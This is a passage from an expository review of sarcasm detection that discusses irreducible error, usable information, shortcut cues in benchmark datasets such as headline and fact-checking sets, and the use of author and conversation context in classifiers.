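The loss is lowest where 0.3/q = 0.7/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.3. Training therefore pushes the classifier towards the answer "30% likely to be sarcastic". The average loss is then 0.88 bits, the same as the conditional entropy. An answer of 50% would raise the average loss to 1 bit, and an answer of 1% would raise it to 2 bits because it would be badly wrong about the 30 sarcastic posts. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) credit Dawid with the general result that, under log loss, the best answer is the probability itself and the remaining loss is its entropy.

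More posts of the same kind only make the estimate of 30% more precise. Its standard error falls from about 4.6 percentage points with 100 posts to about 0.5 with 10,000. The estimate stays near 30%, but the classifier would need estimates closer to 0% or 100% to tell the sarcastic posts from the sincere ones. A larger model trained on the same inputs gives the same 30%.

### General knowledge can in principle be learned

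The fact that people who enjoy a film usually stay to the end applies equally to every text in a collection. Adding it to every input would leave the lowest possible error unchanged, because identical texts would remain identical. A classifier still needs this fact, or something equivalent, to label "I loved the movie so much that I left during the interval" correctly. But the correct label is the same whoever posts the sentence, so it depends on the text alone, and a model can in principle learn the rule that connects the text to the label.

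Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a probability of 50% in both cases. Looking the word up in a dictionary would settle its meaning, but no reference book would help predict the coin toss.

Parde and Nielsen's classifier missed sarcastic tweets that required knowledge of the world, as well as tweets that showed no sarcasm once the hashtag was removed. A better-informed model might have caught many of the first kind. The second kind probably contained little evidence that any model could use.

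Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide avoidable error into two parts. The type of model may be too simple to represent the best rule, or there may be too little training data for the model to find it. A classifier that only counts words has the first problem. It can learn weights for particular words and phrases, but it cannot otherwise represent the idea that leaving a film early conflicts with loving it.

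The shortage of data is harder to overcome, because different texts depend on different facts and many of those facts rarely matter. If one tweet in 10,000 requires a particular fact, a training set of 4,000 tweets, about the number that Parde and Nielsen used, has a 67% chance of containing no such tweet. Even if the set contains one, the classifier learns only that the tweet was sarcastic, not why, so it may miss the sarcasm in the next tweet that relies on the same fact.

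Sometimes a classifier can't learn the missing information from any amount of similar data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a constructed case that has two types of input. Labels for the first type are coin flips, and a single hidden fact determines the label of every input of the second type. If the training data contain only the first type, even a million examples give no information about the hidden fact, but one example of the second type is enough to determine it. If the second type makes up a small share η of the data, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/η.

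Real collections are less extreme, but tweets about American politics are also unlikely to teach a classifier how to interpret a remark about *Crime Patrol*, the Indian television series. An encyclopedia article about the series might help more than another 100,000 such tweets. This is one reason to start from a language model, whose training texts are far more varied.

Facts that change over time can move a text from one category to the other. "The trains are running beautifully today" is probably sincere on most days and sarcastic during a strike. In a collection from a month without strikes, the label follows from the text. In a collection that covers several years, the same sentence appears with both labels, and a classifier without the date faces the same kind of limit as it does with "Great." A classifier trained only on the month without strikes may also be very confident and wrong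 during a strike, because nothing in its data suggests that the sentence could be sarcastic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare such changes to someone replacing a coin partway through a series of tosses, which undermines both the predictions and any estimate of how uncertain they are.

### Can a model write the missing context itself?

Many language models write out some reasoning before they answer. Given the post "Great.", a model might write that the author seems to have backed the losing candidate, and then use that sentence as if it were context. The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, rules this out as a source of new information. It states that no processing of a signal can increase what the signal reveals about something else. If a model produces a text T from the input X alone, then:

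I(Y; T | X) = 0, and so H(Y | X, T) = H(Y | X)

The generated text leaves the uncertainty about the label exactly where it was. This remains true if the model makes random choices while writing.

In the election example, a classifier that relies on such text anyway does worse than one that always answers "not sarcastic". Suppose the model writes "the author backed the loser" for 35 randomly chosen posts and "the author backed the winner" for the other 65. These are the right proportions, but because the choice is random, about 30% of the posts in each group will be sarcastic, as in the whole collection. A classifier that labels the first group sarcastic and the second not sarcastic gets about 10.5 posts right in the first and 45.5 in the second, or 56 in total, compared with 70 for always answering "not sarcastic".

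Xu and Yu apply the argument to reasoning about a pupil's wrong answer. They note that the argument does not imply that longer reasoning makes models overconfident, which only experiments can establish. Asking the pupil a new question does add information. An answer to (−3)² would distinguish the two mistakes, since one gives −9 and the other −6. The question has to be well chosen, because a pupil who keeps the minus sign outside the power gets −8 for (−2)³, which is also the correct answer.

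Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, extends the argument to any model of any size. Information about the correct output passes from the full situation to the input, then to the model's internal state, and then to its answer. Each step can lose some of that information but not add any. Majumdar defines a "reliability ceiling" as I(X;Y)/H(Y), the share of the uncertainty about the output Y that the input X can remove. For the "Great." posts the ceiling is 0, since every input is the same. Adding the author's side to the input raises it to (0.88 − 0.38)/0.88, or 57%. A classifier can still get 70% of the posts right when the ceiling is 0, because the ceiling measures the share of uncertainty removed rather than accuracy.

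The argument assumes that the model has no other information about the situation. But the training data may have included the post and its replies, or the input may name a well-known author whose politics the model has stored. In those cases, the model's parameters contain situational context about that particular text, so it can do better than the limit suggests. A bare "Great." doesn't identify its author, so the model can't use any stored information about the author's politics.

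Writing out intermediate steps can help with general knowledge, because the model may have the relevant fact but fail to use it. *Why think step by step?* (2023) gives the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" Pages about France mention Paris, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages connect France with its capital's climate. A model trained on such pages can answer more easily if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

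Writing out reasoning also helps with questions that need only one fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that letting the language model Gemini-3-Pro reason before answering improved its recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points and of popular facts by 11.3. The leading models in the study could recall between 10% and 20% of facts only by reasoning first. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two causes: the extra text gives the model more room to compute, whatever the words are, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve.

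A model could therefore judge the film sentence better by first writing that people rarely walk out of films they love. Systems that generate commonsense sentences about a text use this idea. The same technique cannot reveal which candidate the author of "Great." supported.

### Information that a classifier can use

Processing a text often improves predictions, which seems to conflict with the data processing inequality. Xu, Zhao and colleagues explain this with the example of encrypted messages in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt an intercepted message, so in Claude Shannon's standard sense, the encrypted version contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original. In practice, a human reader or a text classifier can learn almost nothing from it until it is decrypted.

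Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set of models V, such as all the classifiers one could get by training a particular network. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log loss that any model in V can reach when it receives the input. H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without the input. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, these quantities equal Shannon's. If V is smaller, the remaining uncertainty is the same or larger. Decrypting a message adds no Shannon information but a great deal of usable information. Writing out a stored fact before answering can also be understood as adding usable information without adding Shannon information.

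To apply the measure to text classifiers, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, train the same language model twice. One version learns from texts and their labels, and the other receives an empty input each time and so learns only how common each label is. The difference between their losses on new texts estimates the usable information. For a single text with correct label y, the value is:

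log₂ (probability of y given the text) − log₂ (probability of y given nothing)

In the election example, both versions would give every post a 30% chance of being sarcastic, so the value would be zero for all of them. If the input included the author's side, a sarcastic post by a supporter of the loser would score log₂(0.8/0.3), or about 1.4 bits. A sarcastic post by a supporter of the winner would score −3.3 bits, because the context makes the correct label very unlikely. The average over all 100 posts is 0.50 bits, which equals the drop in entropy from 0.88 to 0.38 bits.

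The value also depends on where the text comes from. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that "That was great!" with the label "positive" would have different values in a set of restaurant reviews and a set of film reviews. Likewise, the 30% in the election example applies only to that collection. Among product reviews, "Great." might be sarcastic once in 50 times, which would make its lowest possible error 2%.

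A low value can mean that the information is absent, that the model cannot use it, or that the label is wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the most difficult sentences in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English were mislabelled. If a stronger model does better with the same input, the information was there. If no model does better, this suggests that the information is missing but doesn't prove it. We can rarely estimate P(y|x) by counting how often each label occurs with a text, because nearly all texts except very short posts occur only once. Apart from sampling noise, a classifier's error rate on new texts gives only an upper limit on the lowest possible error.

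A high value can also be misleading. In a widely used hate speech dataset, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that just 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information that the language model BERT could use. The measure counts any cue that predicts the label in the dataset, including cues that have little to do with whether a post is hateful.

### Chance or ignorance?

Researchers often describe these limits by distinguishing aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to ignorance. On the usual account, more data reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote an example about weather forecasters, who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% without much confidence because they have little data. For a classifier that receives only "Great.", the 30% chance of sarcasm would be aleatoric,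 and any doubt about whether the true share is 30% or 35% would be epistemic.

One objection is that the labels of the "Great." posts aren't random, because each author knows whether they were being sarcastic. The label looks random only because the input leaves out what would determine it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this point. They show two classes that overlap when each case has one measurement but separate completely when it has two, and conclude that the terms have a clear meaning only once the contents of the input are fixed. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise describes aleatoric uncertainty as something that more data of the same kind cannot reduce but additional measurements can.

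The objection matters more for systems that can ask questions or look things up. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss a user who asks a chatbot, without naming a country, when the first Harry Potter film came out. The uncertainty is aleatoric at that moment because the question has several correct answers. But the chatbot could ask which country the user means, so the uncertainty is reducible and therefore epistemic. They also point out that more training data can't solve this problem, because only the user has the missing information. In one of the seven definitions they compare, the two terms merely indicate which uncertainties a practitioner intends to reduce.

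Young's constructed case shows that the usual account is inconsistent as well as vague. The uncertainty about the hidden fact comes from ignorance, since anyone who knew the fact would have no uncertainty left, yet more data of the same kind never reveal it. Young therefore separates uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that only a different source would remove. This distinction is more useful in practice than the simple contrast between chance and ignorance because a researcher can use it to decide what to collect, such as more varied text for rare facts about the world or information about each author for "Great."

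Majumdar allows for a kind of uncertainty that no source can remove, where the correct output depends on a reader's judgement and has no fixed value. Intended sarcasm should mostly avoid this problem, since the author can usually say what they meant. Perceived sarcasm is more prone to it because readers disagree, but some of what looks subjective is missing context about the reader. American and Indian readers differed over the remark about being at work on a sunny day, so a classifier given an annotator's country could predict that annotator's label better than one given only the text.

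## Why can test scores hide the failure?

A classifier that lacks the fact that determines a label still has to choose one, and training rewards any cue that makes the choice right more often. If the test texts come from the same collection as the training texts, the cue works on both. The classifier then gets a good score without the knowledge the task was supposed to require.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation between a label and a feature spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the task. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on such a correlation. For example, most photographs of ducks show water, so a program can separate waterbirds from landbirds quite well by using the background. That correlation exists in nature, but others arise from the way researchers collect their data.

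*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, first looks for attributes a with P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), meaning that texts with the attribute have label y more or less often than texts in general. Because a classifier may not use every correlation in the data, the method then tests which of these attributes the trained classifier relies on. The inequality also holds for good evidence, such as the star rating of a product review, so someone still has to judge which attributes are spurious.

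### Markers of sarcasm

Surface markers of sarcasm are a borderline case. Wallace and colleagues trained an irony classifier on Reddit comments, and its strongest clues included exclamation marks, "yeah" and "shocked". None of these makes a remark sarcastic, but writers often add such markers to help readers notice the sarcasm, and readers do use them.

Lemmens, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2020), in *Sarcasm Detection Using an Ensemble Approach*, tested how well sarcasm can be detected from style alone. One of their classifiers received only a reply's grammatical patterns, emotion words and short strings of characters, including punctuation. Half of the texts were sarcastic, and this classifier reached an F1 of 62.0 out of 100 on Reddit comments and 66.5 on tweets. Their full system, which added three classifiers that also received the two preceding messages, scored 66.7 and 74.0. Style therefore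 accounted for most of the full system's improvement over guessing.

People also use these markers when they are sincere. Of the 235 tweets that Parde and Nielsen's classifier wrongly called sarcastic, 109 contained a lot of punctuation. One was a fan's praise for a Rihanna song, with five exclamation marks in a row. A classifier that depends on markers will also tend to miss the unmarked sarcasm that people write for readers who share their background knowledge. If a test contains mostly clearly marked sarcasm, these misses will barely lower the score.

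### Recognising the publisher

*Sarcasm Detection using Hybrid Neural Network* (2019) introduced a dataset of 26,709 news headlines as a cleaner alternative to tweets. The sarcastic headlines come from The Onion, a satirical news site, and the others from the news site HuffPost. The researchers expected few wrong labels because The Onion publishes only satire.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi trained the small language model DistilBERT on this dataset and two others, each with equal numbers of sarcastic and non-sarcastic texts. It labelled 96.1% of the headlines correctly, but only 69.1% of the tweets from the 2018 irony competition and 68.0% of a set of Reddit comments.

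*News Headlines Dataset For Sarcasm Detection* (2022) takes its sarcastic headlines from two sections of The Onion, News in Brief and News in Photos, and its non-sarcastic headlines from HuffPost's general archive. Because the publisher determines every label, a classifier could get them all right by telling the two sites apart, without detecting any sarcasm. The sites differ in topic and phrasing, as in The Onion's frequent stories about an "area man", and the headlines also come from different kinds of pages.

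DistilBERT may have reached 96% without this shortcut. A headline usually makes sense on its own, whereas the Reddit comments were missing the conversation around them. DistilBERT also trained on about seven times as many headlines as tweets. Testing it on headlines from a different satirical site and a different newspaper would help show whether it relied on the shortcut.

Researchers can also try to stop a classifier from using the publisher. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) mentions a satire detector trained in this way. Typically, a second network learns to predict the publisher from the classifier's internal representation of a text, and training penalises the classifier when the prediction is correct. This method can't work with only The Onion and HuffPost, because publisher and label always coincide, so removing information about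 the publisher also removes information about the label. The training data need several publishers for each label.

The effect of a publisher shortcut is easier to see in fake news detection. In the ISOT dataset, every real article comes from the news agency Reuters and every fake one from websites flagged as unreliable. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, found that even simple classifiers based on word counts scored 100% on ISOT articles they had not seen, as did XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model. But the ISOT-trained XLM-RoBERTa got only 50.1% right on WELFake, a dataset with more varied sources, where labeling every article fake would have scored 55%. The macro-F1 scores Haroon reports for such transfer tests are lower than is possible at these accuracies, so the paper contains a calculation error and its exact figures may be unreliable.

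Haroon also examined an Urdu dataset in which fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. A classifier trained on it labeled 99.7% of the articles in a second Urdu dataset fake. Real and fake articles in the second dataset both average at least 160 words, so the classifier may have learned that long articles are fake. Yet when Haroon cut every article in the first dataset to 50 words and retrained, macro-F1 on that dataset fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. Other cues evidently worked almost as well there, so a high score on the original dataset is weak evidence of which cues a classifier would use elsewhere.

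### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, trained the language model BERT on one sarcasm dataset at a time and tested it on the others. The four datasets were their own collection of replies to everyday situations, lines from sitcoms, posts from debate forums, and iSarcasmEval, whose writers labelled their own texts. Half of the texts in each dataset were sarcastic, so random guessing would give an F-score of about 0.50.

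| BERT trained on | Everyday replies | Sitcoms | Debate forums | iSarcasmEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday replies (observers' labels) | **0.70** | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Sitcoms | 0.52 | **0.63** | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Debate forums | 0.44 | 0.46 | **0.77** | 0.45 |
| iSarcasmEval | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 | **0.59** |

Eight of the twelve scores on datasets the classifiers were not trained on are no better than chance. The classifier trained on debate forums had the highest score on its own dataset and failed on all the others.

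To find out why, Jang and Frassinelli compared the words in two groups of sarcastic texts: those that only the BERT trained on the same dataset had recognised, and those that only BERT models trained on other datasets had recognised. In the debate forums, the words distinctive of the first group expressed anger or were swear words. In the sitcoms, they concerned family and achievement, perhaps because the characters of *The Big Bang Theory* often talk about success. In the everyday replies, they included religious words, mostly from expressions such as "oh my god".

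Jang and Frassinelli conclude that sarcasm comes in different styles, which no single dataset represents. On this view, swearing may be a real feature of sarcasm among people arguing about gun control, and the classifier's training data lacked examples of friends teasing each other. Yi, Xia and Long (2025), in *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, provide some evidence that style is not the main obstacle. Three of their six datasets contain different kinds of sarcasm (general sarcasm, rhetorical questions and exaggeration) but come from the same debate forums and the same annotators. BERT scored between 0.64 and 0.79 when trained on one of these three and tested on another, almost as well as when tested on the dataset it was trained on. For all other pairs of different datasets, it scored between 0.30 and 0.65.

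BERT also scored only 0.45 and 0.51 when it was trained on either of two tweet datasets and tested on the other. The tweets' authors labelled one dataset, and linguistics students labelled the other. Much of what BERT learned from each dataset therefore seems to concern where the texts came from and who labelled them.

Some of what a classifier learns about sarcasm does carry over to texts from other sources. Haroon trained XLM-RoBERTa on the debate-forum posts and got an F1 of 0.642 on tweets from the 2018 competition, compared with 0.688 for the same model trained on tweets. This is hard to reconcile with Yi and colleagues' results, where BERT scored between 0.39 and 0.61 on combinations of the same sources. Parde and Nielsen (2018), in *#SarcasmDetection is soooo general!*, got results far below their baseline when they trained only on texts from another source. But when they added those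 texts to examples from the target source and let the classifier weight general and source-specific cues separately, the classifier did better than with the target examples alone.

Scores can also drop when the training and test texts come from different countries. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on English from countries where it is the main native language do worse on English from countries where it is mostly a second language, especially for sarcasm.

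Datasets sometimes include extra information that gives the label away. *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion* (2025) examines a dataset of sitcom scenes with video and sound. Some characters are sarcastic far more often than others, and a classifier can use canned laughter to recognize a joke. The dataset also labels the displayed and hidden emotions, which differ in 99% of the sarcastic cases. Annotators who have understood that a line is sarcastic will record a hidden emotion that differs from the displayed one, so a classifier given both labels receives the annotators' conclusion as input. The researchers built a new version of the dataset without these emotion labels. An author's posting history can become a shortcut in much the same way as a character's name.

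### Checking claims without the evidence

FEVER is a dataset for training programs to check claims against Wikipedia. The program receives a claim and some evidence, and must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims alone. It chose the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. A leading system that did read the evidence scored only about 8 percentage points higher.

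The FEVER annotators had created false claims by altering true ones, and they often did so by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, as were 87% of those of "refused to". To find such phrases, Schuster and colleagues scored each phrase w and label l by:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log(p(l|w) / p(l))

The logarithm is large if the phrase makes the label much more likely than usual. Multiplying by p(w, l) keeps rare phrases from dominating the list.

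A claim-only classifier could also succeed through background knowledge. Someone who knows that Tim Roth is English can reject the claim that he is American without seeing any evidence. To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers trained another model on the claims twice, starting once from word representations learned from a large body of text and once from random ones. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of the advantage came from the dataset itself.

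They then built a test set in which the claim alone does not reveal the label. For each of 239 pairs of a claim and its evidence, they wrote a second pair with a conflicting fact but the same relation between claim and evidence. One original claim says that Tim Roth is an English actor, and its evidence supports it. In the new pair, both the claim and the evidence say that he is American. Combining each claim with the other's evidence gives two more pairs, in which the evidence refutes the claim. Every claim and every piece of evidence now appears once with each label, so a classifier that reads only one of them can do no better than 50%.

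With the evidence in its input, BERT got 86.2% right on the original pairs with these two labels and 58.3% on the new test. Stored knowledge might explain part of this drop, because the invented evidence is often false and may conflict with what BERT learned from Wikipedia. But a model without this pre-training fell almost as far, from 80.8% to 55.9%.

Changing the training helps only a little. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to examples that go against the usual pattern, such as true claims containing "did not". This raised BERT's score on the new test to 61.6%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses a deliberately weak model to pick up the easy cues, so that the main model learns mainly from what remains. This raised BERT from 55.1% to 60.0%, but its accuracy on the ordinary test fell from 85.6% to 82.0%. The best competing method in that comparison reached 66.3%.

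Real-world claims contain cues too. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that on two collections of such claims, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, the language model RoBERTa did better with the claim alone than with the claim and its accompanying text. However, that text was not actual evidence, so ignoring it may have been sensible.

### Does better accuracy require prejudice?

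Nimase and Hong (2024), in *When Do "More Contexts" Help with Sarcasm Recognition?*, combined several numerical representations of each text, produced by models trained on different kinds of writing, including tweets. This raised accuracy on one set of debate-forum posts to 84.0%, from 75.2% for the best single representation. The word "contexts" is slightly misleading, because the classifier received no information about the author or the conversation, only more stored knowledge to apply to the same words. Nimase and Hong argue that a classifier could correct some of the remaining errors only by adopting a prejudice.

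The researchers then read some of the remaining errors, including a post that begins "The tactics pro-lifers use make the Nazis look like the little league." They write that a model may need a negative view of pro-lifers to understand the sarcasm. But the post is labeled "not sarcastic", and the classifier called it sarcastic. To get the label right, a classifier would need to know that some people sincerely say such things about their opponents, but it wouldn't need to share their opinion.

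In the other example, the writer says that an organisation has a political agenda and compares trusting a source to believing a Coke commercial about the taste of Coke. The post is labelled "sarcastic", but the classifier missed the sarcasm. Nimase and Hong suggest that the classifier would need a bias against conspiracy theorists, but the post mentions no conspiracy theorists. A reader can understand the comparison from general knowledge about advertising, and could probably understand the rest from the message that the post answers.

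Nimase and Hong give four more examples that the combined classifier got right and the earlier ones got wrong. Three are plain complaints labeled "not sarcastic", including "Katie pisses me off so bad", about a contestant on *The Apprentice*. They say that the classifier may have become biased against Katie. A simpler explanation is that it took an angry sentence literally. They could have tested their explanation by replacing "Katie" with other names and checking whether the predicted label changed, but they report no such test.

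The last example supports them better. A self-described "ignorant layman" cannot see how anyone could deny that the genetic code was intelligently designed. The label is "sarcastic", but a believer in intelligent design could write the same words sincerely. As with "Great.", a classifier that receives only the text can at best choose the more common meaning, which here would mislabel the sincere believers. The classifier lacks situational context rather than a prejudice.

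### Tests that expose shortcuts

The rebuilt FEVER test works because identical text appears with opposite labels. The same design can test sarcasm detection. If "That's wonderful news" appears once after a promotion and once after a burst pipe, a classifier that ignores the situation will get exactly one of the two right. Some meme datasets similarly pair the same words with different pictures. But people have to write or select the pairs, so these tests tend to be small and somewhat artificial.

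A cheaper method is to remove part of the input that people need and see how much of the score survives. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, did this with tests of whether one sentence follows from another, a task similar to checking a claim against evidence. They measured:

R = 100 × (score after removal − chance) / (score before removal − chance)

On MNLI, a common test of this kind, a RoBERTa model scored 87.8%. With every noun deleted, it was still right about 73% of the time, keeping 72% of its advantage over chance. Seven current and older large language models that answered without reasoning first kept between 36% and 70% of their advantage. On ANLI, whose questions were written specifically to fool strong models, all these systems kept only 14% to 29%. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it was tested on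 only 400 items per task.

The models might have seen the MNLI questions during training. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. When they deleted the nouns, all eight large language models again lost less of their performance on items in MNLI's style than on items written without its usual cues. When they deleted function words such as "not" instead, the pattern reversed, as one would expect if the models were using those words as a shortcut.

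Removing part of the input cannot always show whether a model relies on a shortcut or on knowledge. The same researchers found that models also did well on damaged questions from BioASQ, a biomedical test, because they had learned many of the answers in training. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) hid the names in 2,554 real claims and tested the language model Qwen3-14B on them without evidence. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims that the model labelled correctly fell from 42% to 13%. They infer that the names had helped it recall how each story turned out. But hiding names can also make a claim impossible for anyone to judge, such as the claim that an unnamed country has developed a vaccine against an unnamed disease. A control model whose training data ended before the outcomes were known changed in the opposite direction,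 which makes their explanation more plausible.

Testing on texts from a source absent from the training data can show that a classifier relies on clues about the publisher, though a low score can also mean that the new source uses the label differently. Splitting the data by date helps keep a classifier from using information that appeared after the label was assigned. In April 2020, Facebook removed posts saying that people had made the COVID-19 virus in a laboratory, and in May 2021 it allowed them again. A program that checks the claim today may find articles that were not available to fact-checkers in 2020.

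Lu and Setiawan compared a model's accuracy with and without evidence published after each claim. The model judged 78.2% of claims correctly with only the earlier evidence and 84.4% with all of it. They attribute about half of this gain to hindsight. The rest arises because restricting the evidence left the model with less to read. They could find a reliable publication date for only 40% of the evidence, and more than half of the claims had no evidence that was certain to predate them.

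## Does it help to show the classifier the conversation and the author?

The obvious remedy for a post that says only "Great." is to give the classifier the missing context. Researchers have mainly tried adding the author's other posts and the messages the post answers. Both usually raise test scores, but it is harder to tell whether the classifier judges individual remarks better or has only learned which people tend to call their own remarks sarcastic.

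### Adding the author

Bamman and Smith (2015), in *Contextualized Sarcasm Detection on Twitter*, collected 19,534 tweets, all replies to other tweets. Half ended with #sarcasm or #sarcastic, and the researchers deleted these hashtags. They first trained a classifier on features of the tweet itself, such as its words, grammar and capital letters. Then they added features of the message it answered, the audience (the person answered, and how often the two had written to each other) and the author. The author features included the 100 words most characteristic of the person's earlier tweets, their usual topics and mood, and their profile.

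The classifier was 75.4% accurate from the tweet alone. Separately adding the message being answered, information about the audience and information about the author raised accuracy to 77.3%, 79.0% and 84.9% respectively. Adding all three raised it to 85.1%, so information about the author was enough for nearly all of the improvement. A classifier given only the author's 100 characteristic words, without the tweet, was 81.2% accurate.

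The way the researchers collected the sincere tweets probably explains much of this. They took them from users who had never used either hashtag, so every sarcastic tweet came from someone who tags sarcasm and every sincere tweet from someone who does not. A classifier that could tell these two kinds of user apart would get every label right without reading a tweet. The researchers never put the same author in both the training and the test data, which stops a classifier from memorising individuals but not from learning what people who tag sarcasm are generally like.

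Some of the strongest cues fit this explanation, such as being male, being in a US time zone, and having "sarcasm", "chemistry" or "#atheist" in one's profile. None of these indicates which of a person's remarks are sarcastic. If someone tagged 10 of their 3,200 tweets as sarcastic, most of the other 3,190 were presumably sincere. The test contained no untagged tweets by people who used the tag, so it could not show whether the classifier would wrongly call those tweets sarcastic.

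In these data, the audience features that predicted sarcasm were that the writer and the person they were replying to had not mentioned each other, that they lived in different time zones, or that the person they were replying to was a celebrity. Psychologists had found, by contrast, that people use sarcasm mostly with those they know well. Bamman and Smith take this difference as evidence that people add the sarcasm hashtag for readers who might otherwise misunderstand them.

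### A count or a learned vector

SARC, the collection of Reddit comments, is a fairer test because it includes only authors who have used the sarcasm tag "/s". Its balanced version consists of pairs of replies to the same comment, one tagged and one not.

Kolchinski and Potts (2018), in *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection*, used SARC to compare two ways of representing an author. Both start from a network that reads the comment. The simpler way adds two numbers, which are how many sarcastic and non-sarcastic comments the author has in the training data. These serve as a prior, meaning an estimate of how likely sarcasm is before the classifier looks at the words. If sarcastic comments are worded in much the same way whoever writes them, the ideal way to combine the two is:

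odds(sarcastic | text, author) = odds(sarcastic | author) × P(text | sarcastic) / P(text | sincere)

Suppose a comment's wording is twice as common in sarcastic comments as in sincere ones. If 8 of the author's 10 earlier comments were sarcastic, the odds that this one is sarcastic are 4 × 2 = 8, or a probability of 89%. If only 2 of the 10 were, the odds are 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, or 33%. The network has to learn how to use the counts, so it only approximates this calculation.

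The other method gives each author a vector, here a list of 15 numbers. The numbers start random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. A vector can in principle capture more than a rate, for example that a particular person's praise of politicians is usually mockery. Authors missing from the training data get counts of zero or a shared random vector, so neither method has any information about them.

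The table shows macro-F1 scores out of 100 and includes CASCADE, an earlier system, for comparison. In the "natural" columns, sarcastic comments are as rare as in the forum itself, making up 3.06% of comments in the politics forum and 0.53% in AskReddit, a general question forum.

| Author information | All forums, balanced | Politics, balanced | Politics, natural | AskReddit, balanced | AskReddit, natural |
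|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 74.3 | 58.7 | 64.3 | 56.9 |
| Count | 74.0 | **77.6** | **64.7** | **69.1** | **57.7** |
| Vector | 75.3 | 75.1 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 57.1 |
| CASCADE | **77.0** | 75.0 | – | – | – |

The count did best within single forums, which had too few comments to learn a good vector for each author. On the full collection, the count did slightly worse than using no author information, apparently because the network learned to use the counts badly. The vector's advantage there was only half a point, and the confidence intervals overlap.

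The gains are also much smaller than the 9.5 points that Bamman and Smith got from author features, as one would expect if much of their gain came from separating people who tag their sarcasm from people who don't. All the scores are poor when sarcasm is as rare in the data as it is in real use. In the natural politics data, the F1 for "not sarcastic" is close to 100, so a macro-F1 of 64.7 means an F1 of only about 30 for sarcasm.

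Kolchinski and Potts give examples of how information about the author changes a prediction. For a sarcastic comment that it was a good thing Trump would bring back "all those low education high paying jobs", the predicted probability of sarcasm was 0.45 from the text alone, 0.68 with the count and 0.84 with the vector. For a sincere remark that some recipes may not have been discovered yet, it was 0.23 both from the text alone and with the count, but 0.81 with the vector. They noticed that the model with the vector tended to make this mistake on sincere comments.

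*CASCADE* (Hazarika, Cambria and colleagues, 2018) uses far more information about each author, combining a summary of the person's writing style with an estimate of their personality. To summarize style, it joins all of the person's comments into one document and learns a vector that helps to predict the document's words. To estimate personality, it uses a network trained on 2,400 essays whose writers had been assessed for the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and averages the network's output over the person's comments. It also learns a vector for each forum.

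In CASCADE, author information raised accuracy on the balanced collection from 0.65 to 0.77, a much larger gain than Kolchinski and Potts found, while the forum vector alone raised it only to 0.66. But CASCADE's text model was weak, with an F1 of 0.66 by itself, whereas Kolchinski and Potts's network reached 74.8 out of 100 from the text alone. A better text model could therefore have produced most of the improvement that Hazarika and colleagues got from the author profiles.

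The gain also depended on how the researchers merged the style and personality vectors. Accuracy was 0.77 with a statistical method that finds what the two have in common, but 0.66 when they placed the vectors side by side, about the same as with no author information. Hazarika and colleagues blame the lower accuracy on the larger number of parameters, which is possible, but a result this sensitive to the method is weak evidence that personality matters.

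They also credit the forum vectors with some correct classifications that seem to require knowing the preceding comment. One is "Whew, I feel much better now!", a reply to a claim that the recent US presidents were all terrorists. However, the forum vector summarises all of a forum's comments together, so the classifier can hardly have used it to identify the comment being answered.

### Predicting sarcasm without reading the tweet

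Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, tested how well they could detect sarcasm from an author's history alone. They summarized each author's earlier tweets numerically in four ways, including CASCADE's method and a version of it that gives recent tweets more weight. Some models received only the summary, and others also received the tweet being classified. The baseline was an existing network that reads only that tweet.

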